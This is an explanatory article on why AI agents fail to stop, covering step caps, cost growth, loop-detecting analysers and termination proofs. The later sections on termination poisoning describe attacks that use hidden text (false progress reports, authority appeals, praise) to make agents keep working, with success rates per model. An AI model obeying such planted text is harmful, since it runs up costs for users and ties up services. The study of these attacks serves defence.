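# Infinite loops and unbounded recursion in AI agents

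## How an agent runs and what it means not to stop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until something ends the run. People use agents to repair software, search the web, answer mail and manage files. An infinite loop is a run that continues when it should have ended. In unbounded recursion, a related fault, agents keep starting further agents. Both cost money, because each round calls the model again and providers charge by the amount of text. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that such a run can tie up a service for other users and repeat actions that have effects outside the program, such as opening a ticket or writing to a database.

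### The cycle

A language model by itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the host here, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The host combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request that the host run a function, such as a search or a shell command. If the reply contains a tool call, the host runs the function, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The text the model receives is its context, and a step is one model call together with any tool calls that result from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a step a "turn", while Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a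 user's message and the agent's answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first step, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. In the fourth, it replies in plain text with no tool call, so the host ends the run. Nothing in the cycle itself causes that fourth step. If the edit had failed, the host would have continued to another attempt, and would have continued to a four-hundredth in the same way.

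Many tools come from outside the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for offering tools to agents from outside servers. One server might give access to a company's database, another to its files. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the design described in *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only what it needs to answer a request. A server can count the requests it receives, but it has no access to the rest of the run, so only the host can count every step.

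A tool can also be another agent. The host then starts a subagent, which gets its own context, goes through its own cycle and returns only its final answer to the agent that started it.

### How a run ends

Most runs end as in the example, with a reply that contains no tool call. The host treats that reply as the end whether or not the task is complete, and Bolin notes that it may only be a question to the user. Some programs require the model to use a special action, such as "submit", to declare that it is done. In those programs, a model that has finished the work but never uses the action keeps running.

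An outside check can also decide when an agent stops. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a command that lets the user set a goal, such as a score of 90 or above for a web page. Each time the working model tries to stop, a second model checks whether the page meets the goal and sends the first back to work if it doesn't. This guards against stopping too early, but the agent could run forever if it can't reach a score of 90, so Anthropic's example adds "stop after 5 tries".

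The host can also enforce a limit on the number of steps, the time or the money an agent uses. Without a limit, according to Anthropic's documentation, the cycle runs until the model finishes on its own, which is fine for a well-defined task but can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase". Unlike a final answer, a declaration or a passed check, a limit in the host doesn't depend on what the model writes or on the state of the world.

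### Four meanings of "infinite loop"

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about causes and cures comes from mixing them up.

The phrase "infinite loop" makes more sense as a description of an agent's program than of a single run. It means that nothing in the program guarantees that a run will end. Runs that literally never end hardly ever occur, because the money runs out or somebody loses patience. Hou and colleagues similarly define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions without an effective bound. A feedback path is a route by which the result of one step leads to another step of the same kind. An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole path and holds whatever the model or a tool outputs. By this definition, a program can be faulty even if every run so far has ended.

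People also call a run an infinite loop when the agent keeps repeating the same actions, such as opening a file, getting the same error and opening the file again. If a deterministic program with finite memory returns to exactly the same state, it will never stop, because the same state always leads to the same next one. Repeated actions don't prove this for an agent, because its context now includes the earlier attempt, the model's output is usually partly random, and the outside world may have changed. Repetition can also be correct, as when an agent checks every minute whether a slow job has finished.

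Other runs make no progress even though their actions vary. For example, an agent might rephrase a search in fifty ways, or fix one test by breaking another. Because no two steps look alike, an observer has to decide what counts as progress before calling the run stuck. Hou and colleagues exclude such runs from their study because they look for faults by reading source code, which does not show these runs.

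Finally, a run may end, but only after far more steps than the task needs. The user pays for the extra steps even though the run is not strictly infinite. A common measure is the amplification factor, which is the steps, tokens or cost of the disturbed run divided by those of a normal run of the same task. Normal runs, however, vary in length. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same task under the same configuration took anywhere from 7 to 18 steps. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) examined 600 published runs of coding agents and found median lengths from 60 to 134 steps, depending on the model and the program around it. An amplification factor of two in a single run is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong.

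### Repetition and recursion

All four descriptions fit repetition, in which a single agent goes round its own cycle. In recursion, a procedure calls itself before it has finished, and each call waits for the one it started. An agent is recursive in this sense when it hands part of its task to a subagent, which hands part of that to another. Repetition lengthens one context, whereas recursion opens a new one at every level, often with a new step count. A cap of 50 steps per agent therefore does not by itself limit the number of agents, which can multiply from level to level.

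Ordinary recursion has an accidental limit on its depth. Each unfinished call takes up space in a region of memory called the stack, so a function that calls itself without end soon fills the stack and crashes the program. This crash, called a stack overflow, is the older model for depth limits. A chain of subagents has no small shared stack to fill, so someone has to set a depth limit deliberately.

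A single agent's context is something like a stack. Every model has a maximum context size, and a run that fills it must stop. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now avoid this by compaction: as the context nears a set size, the host replaces older material with a shorter version and continues. Compilers do something comparable for certain recursive functions by reusing the memory of a call that has nothing left to do, so an endless recursion that would have crashed runs forever instead. Compaction is useful for long tasks, but it also removes a built-in limit that would have stopped an endless run.

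### What the halting problem does and does not imply

The halting problem is to find a general test that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will eventually stop. A proof Alan Turing published in 1937 implies that no such test exists. If one did, it would be possible to write a program that applies the test to itself and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is that it will stop and stopping if the answer is that it will loop. The test would be wrong about this program either way.

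Because the halting problem is undecidable, no tool can always tell, for every possible agent program and task, which runs will end. Termination can still be proved for particular programs. Automated provers have shown, for example, that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return. A host can also force a run to stop, such as by quitting after 100 steps, without predicting what the model would have done next.

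The standard way to show why the counter works, in computer science, is to find a loop variant, which is a quantity that must fall on every pass through the loop and cannot fall forever. The simplest kind is a whole number that never goes below zero. If it starts at 100 and drops by at least one on each pass, the loop can run at most 100 times, whatever else happens inside it. With a step cap, the number of steps left is a loop variant.

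The quantities that an agent's user would naturally watch are not loop variants. The number of items on a to-do list can rise because the model can add items, and the number of failing tests can rise because an edit can break tests that passed before. Even a proper counter fails if something inside the loop can reset it, so an effective bound must hold regardless of what the model or a tool outputs.

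The argument also requires each pass through the loop to finish. A cap of 100 steps is no help if the tool call at step 3 never returns. Timeouts cover this case. An older form of timeout is the watchdog timer, used in space probes and other machines that no operator can reach. The program must restart the timer at regular intervals, and if the program hangs, the timer runs out and resets the machine. A looping agent would restart such a timer indefinitely, because it keeps completing steps. Stopping it takes either a timer for the whole run that no step can restart, or one that restarts only after a test of progress. Some watchdog timers already work in the second way, restarting only after the machine has passed checks on its own condition.

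### Why long runs cost more than proportionately

A run that is ten times too long usually costs much more than ten times too much. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model reads the whole context again. Let the context start at *s* tokens and grow by *a* tokens per step. The first step reads *s* tokens, the second *s* + *a*, the third *s* + 2*a*, and step number *k* reads *s* + *a*(*k* − 1). Added up, *k* steps read

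*ks* + *ak*(*k* − 1)/2

input tokens. With *s* = 5,000 and *a* = 2,000, 10 steps read 140,000 tokens and 100 steps read 10.4 million, about 74 times as many. The second term, which grows with the square of the number of steps, overtakes the first once *k* passes 1 + 2*s*/*a*. That is 6 steps in this example and 21 steps if each step adds only 500 tokens. The smaller figure may be nearer to ordinary coding work, since Kumar found median tool results of only 118 to 286 tokens, to which the model's own output must be added.

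Caching lowers the bill considerably. As long as the host only appends to the context, each new context begins with the entire previous one, and the provider can reuse the work it did on that part. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, cite price lists on which cached tokens cost between 0.025 and 0.1 times the normal input price. The table applies the 0.1 rate to the same example, assuming that each token is charged at full price once and at the cached rate after that.

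| Steps | Context at the last step | Input tokens read | Bill, in fresh-token equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2,700,000 | 362,700 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | 1,222,700 |

With caching, ten times the steps cost 35 times as much instead of 74. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of sampling the model linear rather than quadratic. The bill still grows quadratically if the provider charges anything for cached tokens, though caching cuts the price of the squared term to a tenth. exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic* analyzes an ordinary programming conversation that cost $12.93. Cached reading made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end.

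Kumar simulated the cache for the 600 runs and found it would supply 98.6% of input tokens, so an estimate that ignores caching is about seven times too high. The number of steps accounted for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of tool results for 4%. The link between steps and cost is partly arithmetic, as the formula shows, and Kumar does not claim that agents could take fewer steps and still succeed as often. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), however, applications that rearrange their context at each step, such as research agents, could reuse 1% of it or less, so their cost stays close to the full quadratic amount.

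Trimming the context changes the formula. If compaction keeps the context below *M* tokens, *k* steps read at most *kM* tokens, so cost grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that a compression threshold limits the size of each call but not the total over all calls.

Trimming also interferes with caching, because after a change early in the context the provider must reprocess everything that follows it. According to Yang and colleagues, removing *B* tokens saves money only if *RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*, where *R* is the number of steps left, *S* is the number of tokens after the cut, and *c* is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. At *c* = 0.1, for example, removing 1,000 tokens that precede 5,000 others saves money only if more than 45 steps remain. In their experiments with two models, hiding all but the ten latest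 tool results cut costs by 19% and 25% when cached tokens were billed at full price, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached tokens were billed at a tenth of that. The condition assumes that trimming doesn't change the agent's later actions, but agents that lost information often took more steps.

People who write about agents that do not stop disagree about what is at fault and which remedy to rely on. The fault may lie in a program without an effective bound, a model that misjudges when its task is finished, tools whose outputs keep leading the model to repeat steps, or a design that lets agents start other agents freely. The proposed remedies are hard limits in the host, better judgement in the model, and software that detects a loop while it is running.

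## Loops as programming errors

The simplest explanation for an agent that does not stop is that a programmer left out a limit. A program that waits for a network reply with no timeout has a bug, even if the network nearly always replies. A program that keeps calling a model as long as the model's output requests another call has the same kind of bug. Developers know that models sometimes misread a result or repeat a search, and the code they write determines how many times that can happen. If the fault is in the code, someone can find it by reading the code before any user pays for a runaway run.

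Hou and colleagues make the most detailed case that these loops are programming errors. They call a program faulty if it has a feedback path that can repeatedly reach costly actions, or actions that add to its stored text, with no effective limit on the whole path. Most frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, offer limits, but developers leave them out, switch them off or attach them to something other than the path that repeats.

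### A wrapper that repeats while the model searches

Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source agent platform that uses code called wrappers to adapt different companies' models to a common interface. The wrapper for models from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, contains a loop. On each pass, it sends the conversation to the model and reads a field in the reply called the finish reason. The value "tool_calls" means that the model wants a tool before it answers. If the tool is a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a matching tool message to the conversation and repeats the loop. Any other finish reason ends the loop.

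In an ordinary run, the model searches a few times and then answers. But the wrapper doesn't count passes or measure time, so if the model kept outputting search requests, the loop would continue, and each search would make the next call longer. The model's output controls the loop's exit, so Hou and colleagues do not accept that exit as a bound.

The code also contains a "break" statement, but it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in one reply. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the wrapper adds nothing to the conversation and the outer loop sends the model the same text again. The outer loop would never end if the model always gave the same reply to the same text.

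A careful developer could easily write this loop. A sample program in Moonshot AI's documentation has the same loop condition, and the company's *use kimi api to complete tool calls* explains that the loop is there because the model usually makes more than one tool call, especially when it searches online. Bisheng's developers may have started from the sample, though that is a guess. The loop is harder to notice because it is inside the wrapper. Someone who builds an agent on the wrapper and caps it at 10 steps will count each use of the wrapper as one model call, however many times the loop runs.

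### From source code to a graph

Hou and colleagues' analyser, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), reads Python source code without running it. It covers eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which have different names for the same things. A limit on repetition, for example, may be called "max_iterations", "max_turns" or "recursion_limit". Many loops also contain no loop statement. In LangGraph, a developer declares steps and the connections between them, and the framework repeats the steps. In AutoGen, a group of agents can answer one another until some condition ends the chat.

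IAL-Scan therefore begins by translating each project into a common description that lists the functions and agents, the conditions for continuing, the calls to models and tools, the data that grows, and any limits and exits. The translation depends on rules written for each framework. When Hou and colleagues switched the rules off, the number of reports on the same projects rose from 74 to 276, while the real faults among them fell from 68 to 61.

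Next, IAL-Scan turns the description into a graph. The nodes are mainly loops, costly calls and updates to growing data. An arrow from one node to another means the first can lead to the second through an ordinary function call, a framework's transition or a retry after an error.

It then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes, each as large as possible, in which every node can reach every other by following the arrows. A simple graph of the Bisheng wrapper has five nodes: start, model call, web search, append and return. Arrows lead from start to the model call, from there to the web search, on to append, and back to the model call. Another arrow leads from the model call to return. The model call, web search and append form a component because each can reach the other two. Start and return are outside it because no arrow leads back to start and none leads out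 of return.

A run that continues forever in a finite graph must eventually stay inside one strongly connected component. Standard algorithms find all of these components in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if the arrows of one cycle come from different files. They also find functions that call themselves, which are nodes with arrows to themselves, and delegation cycles, in which agents hand a task back and forth.

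Most cycles in a program are harmless, so IAL-Scan drops those that no agent can reach, along with loops that read a stream, page through results or belong to tests. For each remaining cycle, it identifies what controls whether the loop continues, such as a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a bound covers the path. Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 by default) reads the relevant code for doubtful candidates and can discard them, but cannot add new ones.

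### Why a cap on an inner call does not cover an outer loop

Checking for a bound is the hardest part, because a limit on an inner loop may not limit the outer one. Suppose that an agent may take at most 10 steps to write a report, and that a second model reviews the report and sends the agent back if it is poor. The cap of 10 doesn't guarantee that the program stops, because each rejection starts a new run of the agent with its counter back at zero. After *r* attempts the agent may have taken up to 10*r* steps, and nothing limits *r*. The number of steps left is a loop variant for the inner loop only, since the outer loop resets it.

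If each attempt is limited to 10 steps, a cap of 3 attempts would limit the agent to 30 steps in total. The cap on attempts would not be enough by itself, because a single attempt with no step limit could go on forever. Caps on nested loops multiply, so three nested loops, each capped at 10 passes, allow 1,000 passes through the innermost. A developer who wants a low total has to keep one count that none of the loops can reset, or put a time limit on the whole run.

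Limits can also be hard for an analyser to find. IAL-Scan raised six false alarms in its main test, all involving a real feedback path with an effective bound somewhere unexpected. For example, two workflows kept their counters outside the loop body, and another program relied on a default limit of three iterations that its developer had never written down.

### What the survey found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, totalling 33 million lines of code. They left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. Graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. Two authors independently read the code behind each report and settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, so 92% of the reports were correct. Forty-five of the 68 faults involved LangGraph or AutoGen,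 whose loops often have no visible loop statement.

| Unbounded feedback path | Confirmed faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a declared workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

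Retries are the most common cause of these loops, and the planner in an open-source project called LiteRAG is a typical case. The planner requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until a variable called "success" becomes true. If the program can't parse the reply, it ignores the error and tries again. If it parses the reply but rejects the plan, it sets "success" back to false and tries again. Each retry is another paid model call, and the program has no limit on retries, time or tokens. A model that always made the same formatting mistake would keep the planner running indefinitely.

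Programmers usually add retry loops like this one as a sensible precaution, because models sometimes return malformed text and a second attempt often works. A virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers has a similar loop. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The added messages make each attempt more expensive than the last, and if the conversation's length is causing the empty replies, they also make success less likely.

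### How many faults the analyser misses

Hou and colleagues also tested Codex, a general-purpose AI system, on the 264 projects with candidates, using the same model and a limit of three minutes per project. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed faults, raised 140 alerts in all, and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan. It ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects, so it might have found more with a longer limit. A cruder method, in which the model read parts of the code one file at a time, found 23 of the 68 faults and raised 183 alerts.

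The comparison favors IAL-Scan, which could not miss any of the 68 faults because they were drawn from its own reports. A review of 239 places in the code that only the other two methods had flagged confirmed 7 more faults, so IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 known faults. The true total is unknown because the other methods examined only projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate, and the study did not search the remaining 6,285 projects for missed faults.

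Results also vary from run to run. The graph analysis gave the same 340 candidates each time, but the language model did not always discard the same ones, and three runs kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real faults. Other models used for this stage kept between 41 and 54. Hou and colleagues count all 266 candidates discarded in the main run as false alarms, although the manual review they describe covers only the 74 remaining reports and the other methods' extra alerts. Some of the 266 may well be real faults, since some models discarded more than a dozen confirmed ones.

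### Proofs that a run must end

Source code analysis can sometimes go further and prove that a run will end. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves this for agents with a step cap. It describes agents in a lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs are built from functions. The agent's cycle becomes a function that calls itself and carries a number. A function with the number *n* can call only a copy with *n* − 1, and a copy with 0 returns at once. The number is therefore a loop variant, and the agent makes at most *n* passes. Liu checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

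The result holds whatever the model replies, as long as every model call and tool call returns, which timeouts can ensure, and each pass starts at most one further pass. If each pass started two, the run would still end, but it could take up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 passes, which is more than a million for *n* = 20. This matters for agents that start several subagents at once.

Liu also derives a cost limit of *n* times the price of the most expensive call, and gives the example of 20 steps at $0.01 each, or $0.20. But the developer has to know the price of the most expensive call in advance, and calls become more expensive as the context grows.

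It is often unclear whether a program has a cap. Liu ran a checker on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub and found 88 with no stopping mechanism. Another 95 had a cap but gave the agent no tool for ending its run cleanly, and in 300 the framework handled stopping. The 88 files are more than a tenth of the total, whereas Hou and colleagues found faults in under 1% of projects. The difference may come partly from what each analyser reads, since a configuration file often holds only some of an agent's settings. When Liu examined by hand 50 errors of various kinds that the checker had reported, 23 were false alarms, because the developer had supplied the missing setting in Python code or elsewhere. Reading the Python code as well removed 22 of the 23.

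*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a different check for workflows that developers declare as graphs. The tool tests whether every reachable step has a path to an exit. It caught a brainstorming workflow in which agents took turns speaking with no way to exit. The researchers wrote all 18 workflows in the test set themselves, so the result does not show how common such faults are.

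This check proves only that a path to an exit exists, and a run may never take that path. The Bisheng wrapper would pass, because an arrow leads from the model call to return. Xavier and colleagues also let developers write rules such as "after A, B must follow within *k* steps", which could in principle express a limit on the length of a run. But the pre-release check treats every path through the graph as possible, so it would reject any workflow with a cycle that can postpone B, even if the program limits the cycle to five passes.

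### Testing by running the program

Running a program can settle doubts that reading its code leaves open. One established method is fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues) applies fuzzing to agents with a tool called AgentDoS, which searches for ways to exhaust a server's memory or disk. This is a different fault from an endless loop, though the missing limit is often similar. In one case, an agent would load the same large file into memory as many times as a single request specified.

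AgentDoS first reads the source code to find every place where the agent stores data. It checks whether the data lasts for one exchange, for a whole chat session or until somebody deletes it, because this determines whether a test has to fill the memory in one request or can do so gradually over many. It excludes places that users cannot influence or that already have a size limit.

A language model then writes an ordinary request that should lead the agent to the chosen place in the code. AgentDoS sends the request and scores it by how close the run came to the target and how much memory or disk it used. The score falls each time AgentDoS reuses the request, so the search does not get stuck on one idea. The language model revises the best request, first to reach the target and then to use more resources, until the agent stops responding or 20 minutes have passed. This method is called directed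 fuzzing because each test aims at a particular place in the program.

Luo and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws now have entries in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws. Testing each agent took about six hours of processor time and $44 in model fees. All 36 reports were correct, as expected, because their tool reports a flaw only after the agent has stopped responding.

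The flaws that AgentDoS missed are harder to count. Luo and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.7%, or 36 of 38 known flaws. They found the other two by reading a 5% sample of the places that the tool had not flagged. If the sample is representative, AgentDoS missed about 40 flaws and found only around half of the total. Two cases are very weak evidence for that estimate, but the 94.7% is probably too high.

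Bisheng was among the 20 agents, and AgentDoS found no flaw in it. The tool looked for stored data that could fill a server, and a loop of web searches can run up a large bill long before it fills one. In another agent, one place in the code was safe only because the conversation would fill the model's context before it filled the memory, and compaction could remove that protection.

A test for missing bounds can be much simpler than AgentDoS. An effective bound holds whatever the model outputs, so a developer can replace the model with a few lines of code that always request another tool call, and check whether the host ends the run. For a retry loop, the replacement returns text that the program can't parse. This kind of test has no model fees and needs no specially written request. It covers only the paths the developer thinks to try, but an analyser such as IAL-Scan can list paths to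 test.

### Missing bounds and endless runs

Hou and colleagues confirmed their 68 faults by reading code. They do not report running any of the programs, observing an endless loop or hearing from the developers. The faults are paths that could repeat indefinitely, and how often they do depends on what the models and tools return. In 26 of the 68, the model's output determines when the loop stops, and in 28 a tool's result triggers the retries (a fault can have more than one cause). All 68 lack a strong bound because the definition of a fault requires it, so this isn't evidence that missing bounds cause most endless runs.

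A missing bound matters even if the loop rarely runs long, because nothing limits how long it can run. An outsider may also be able to trigger a long run deliberately, for example by termination poisoning, in which hidden instructions lead an agent to treat its finished task as unfinished. A counter takes only a few lines of code, so even a rare failure can justify adding one.

The 47 faulty projects are 0.7% of those examined. The true share may be higher because IAL-Scan misses some faults, and the count weights little-used and popular programs equally. Even so, the low figure is some evidence that missing bounds don't explain most runs that fail to stop when they should. Unless IAL-Scan misses nearly all such faults, most projects either have no dangerous loop or already limit it, sometimes through a framework default.

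A limit doesn't prevent wasted work either, and the survey leaves out runs that merely make no progress. An agent capped at 200 steps might spend 190 of them rephrasing one search. Because the cap is an effective bound, the program has no fault by Hou and colleagues' definition, but the user pays for 200 steps and gets no answer. A lower cap would reduce the cost, but the agent would still not detect that its searches were unproductive.

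## Loops as a failure to judge when a task is finished

An agent that spends 190 steps rephrasing one search keeps going because the model requests another search at every step instead of answering. On this view, the weak point is the model's judgement of whether its task is finished, and a cap only limits how much extra work a bad judgement can cause.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks to find out what each one checks before continuing. In those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Google, among others, a normal run ends when the model outputs either a reply without a tool call or a special action. The survey also covers step limits, but classes them as a backstop and "not evidence of task completion". Because the survey selected frameworks for coverage, it shows which designs are common but doesn't measure how common they are.

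That output depends on the context, which includes web pages, emails and tool results that other people wrote. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read, so a sentence on a web page can affect whether the run ends.

### Accidental failures to stop

A model that misjudges whether a task is finished can stop too late or too early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as a run in which the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. In premature termination, the agent stops before it has met the task's requirements.

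*Are We There Yet?* (2026) examined agents that operate desktop programs for blind users. Agents failed to recognize when to stop in 410 (19.1%) of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task. GPT-5 did so in 76 of its 431 such attempts (17.6%). In one run, the agent created a new Excel sheet but never declared that it was done and kept adding more sheets. These counts also include agents that stopped too early, so the share that ran too long must be lower.

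*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST, a scheme from UC Berkeley for classifying agents' failures, and lists failure to recognize completion at 12.4%, premature termination at 6.2%, and repeated steps at 15.7%. Repeated steps are a poor sign of trouble, however. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

Agents often stop too soon on long tasks. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write whole software projects, some models declared within 100 steps that they had finished when the work was incomplete, while GPT-5 tended to halt and ask the user whether to proceed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max, given a full research task, wrote a hypothesis and announced after four steps that it was stopping, without having written or run any experiment.

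These results support the claim that models are bad at judging when a task is finished. They are weaker evidence that this mainly causes endless runs, since many of the errors shorten a run.

### Instructions that no amount of work satisfies

Some instructions have no natural end. If an agent must verify every claim, and each verification is itself a claim, then each verification adds another claim to verify. With circular prerequisites, answering one question requires answering a second, which requires a third, which requires the first. With a moving target, the agent is told that its work is partly complete and must reach a higher completion figure, but the figure isn't calculated from anything, so no particular piece of work is sure to raise it. None of these instructions gives the agent a loop variant, because the amount of work left need not fall.

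A person would usually notice that a third check of an obvious fact can't change the answer, and would resent the time. A model may keep checking for several reasons. Requests to double-check look like what a careful user would write, and developers train models to follow instructions and be thorough. Each extra check is sensible on its own, even though the whole series is absurd. The model also doesn't bear the cost of its steps, and unless the host puts a running cost in the context, it has no figure to weigh against the value of one more check. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that judging progress is subjective, and argues that this leaves models open to biases known from psychology, such as deference to authority and reluctance to waste effort already spent.

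In one of their tests, GPT-4o had to name the largest ocean on Earth. Normally it took two steps, a search and an answer. The researchers then planted text asking it to verify the finding, the method of verification and the verification of that method. The agent still found the right answer in its first step, but it then looked for confirmation, read a government page, investigated how the agency measures oceans, checked the surveys behind the measurements and answered at step 8. It may have stopped there because the text asked for only three levels of checking.

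### Termination poisoning

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an early and cruder attempt to trap agents on purpose, added an instruction to keep repeating an action and counted how many tasks the agents then failed. In 144 simulated test cases, the failure rate of agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 15.3% to 59.4%. With GPT-4 it rose from 9.1% to 32.1%, and with Claude 2 from 10.5% to 88.1%.

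In those tests, the instruction was part of the user's own request, which an agent is supposed to obey. An outsider would have to hide it in something the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on two working agents, one for email and one for data files. Loop instructions in the user's request succeeded in 90% of trials with the email agent and 85% with the data-file agent. When the instructions were hidden in an email, they succeeded in 20% of trials, and when hidden in a data file, they never succeeded. All of these models are now obsolete.

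Termination poisoning means giving an agent reasons to treat finished work as unfinished. Xu and colleagues wrote texts that do this without ordering the agent to repeat itself. The texts use ten strategies in four groups: false reports of progress, appeals to biases such as respect for authority, changes to the apparent structure of the task, and praise or invented scores. The researchers tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of real-world questions that require searching, reading files and reasoning. Each model attempted every combination of task and strategy five times, for 3,000 runs per model. Software simulated the tools, generating plausible results in place of real websites.

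On average, the fixed texts made runs 2.33 times as long. Xu and colleagues then built an automated attacker, LoopTrap, which measures how a model responds to four short probes and then writes a text for that model and task. When an attempt fails, a language model examines the run and proposes a revision. These adapted texts made runs 3.57 times as long on average and up to 25 times as long, and multiplied token use by 3.93.

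| Model | Amplification, fixed texts | Amplification, adapted texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 |

Resistance to fixed texts is a poor predictor of resistance to adapted ones. Gemini 3 Pro was among the least affected by fixed texts and the most affected by adapted ones. One passage in the paper lists GPT-4o as the most affected by fixed texts and Gemini 3 Pro as the least, but the detailed results list GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5 instead.

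The instructions that form a logical trap were among the least effective. Endless verification lengthened runs by a factor of 2.12 and circular prerequisites by 1.99, the lowest figure of the ten. With Kimi K2 Thinking, both made runs slightly shorter. Praise combined with encouragement to keep exploring lengthened runs the most, by a factor of 2.71. Since praise contains no logical trap, this fits the view that models are weak at judging what counts as enough.

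The effect also depended on the kind of task. Fake commands from an authority lengthened technology tasks by a factor of 3.58 but mathematics tasks by only 1.68. History tasks were the most vulnerable overall. Xu and colleagues conclude that tasks are less vulnerable when the agent can check its answer objectively.

The study probably makes the danger look larger than it would be in practice. LoopTrap could make up to 60 attempts at each task, and on 86.3% of tasks at least one attempt doubled the length of the run or more, which counted as success. A few of these doublings may be due to chance, since normal runs also vary in length. An attacker also needs a similar agent to practise on, because LoopTrap learns from records of its failed attempts.

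The simulated tools may have contributed as well. In one case, GPT-4o had to find the two ASEAN capitals that are furthest apart, which normally took 6 steps. When an adapted text divided the task into phases and asked for the distance between every pair, the agent took 24 steps. It spent most of them searching site after site for a table of distances that none of the pages contained, so it was correct in judging that it did not yet have the table.

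Most importantly, every average in the study describes runs that ended. A 24-step run costs more than a 6-step run, but an ordinary step cap would often allow both. Developers have also since replaced most of the eight models. How their successors would do is hard to predict, because newer models were not always more resistant. Grok-4 was nearly as vulnerable to fixed texts as the much older GPT-4o-mini.

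### When a run could go on forever

Whether bad judgement can make a run literally endless depends on how the chance of stopping changes as the run goes on. Let *p*<sub>*k*</sub> be the chance that the agent stops at step *k*, given that it has got that far, and suppose that it is always below 1. The chance that the agent never stops is the product of its chances of continuing at each step:

(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)…

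*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule that this product is zero exactly when the sum *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + … is infinite. Because 1 − *p* is never more than *e*<sup>−*p*</sup>, the product is at most *e* raised to minus the sum, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite, the terms beyond some step add up to less than 1, and the chance of stopping after that step can't exceed their total. The agent therefore has some chance of reaching that step and then never stopping.

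If an agent has a constant 10% chance of stopping at each step, the chances add up to infinity over unlimited steps, so every run eventually ends, after 10 steps on average. Only about 0.5% of runs last beyond 50 steps, and about 1 in 38,000 last beyond 100.

Du and colleagues describe a small network whose chance of stopping falls quickly. At step *t* the chance is 1/(*e*<sup>*t*</sup> + 1), which gives 50% at the start (*t* = 0), then 27%, 12%, 5% and 2%. These chances add up to only about 0.96. The process stops with probability 0.702 and continues forever with probability 0.298, even though it could have stopped at any step. Almost all of the runs that stop do so within the first few steps. An agent that behaved like this would look fine in most tests and never stop in the rest.

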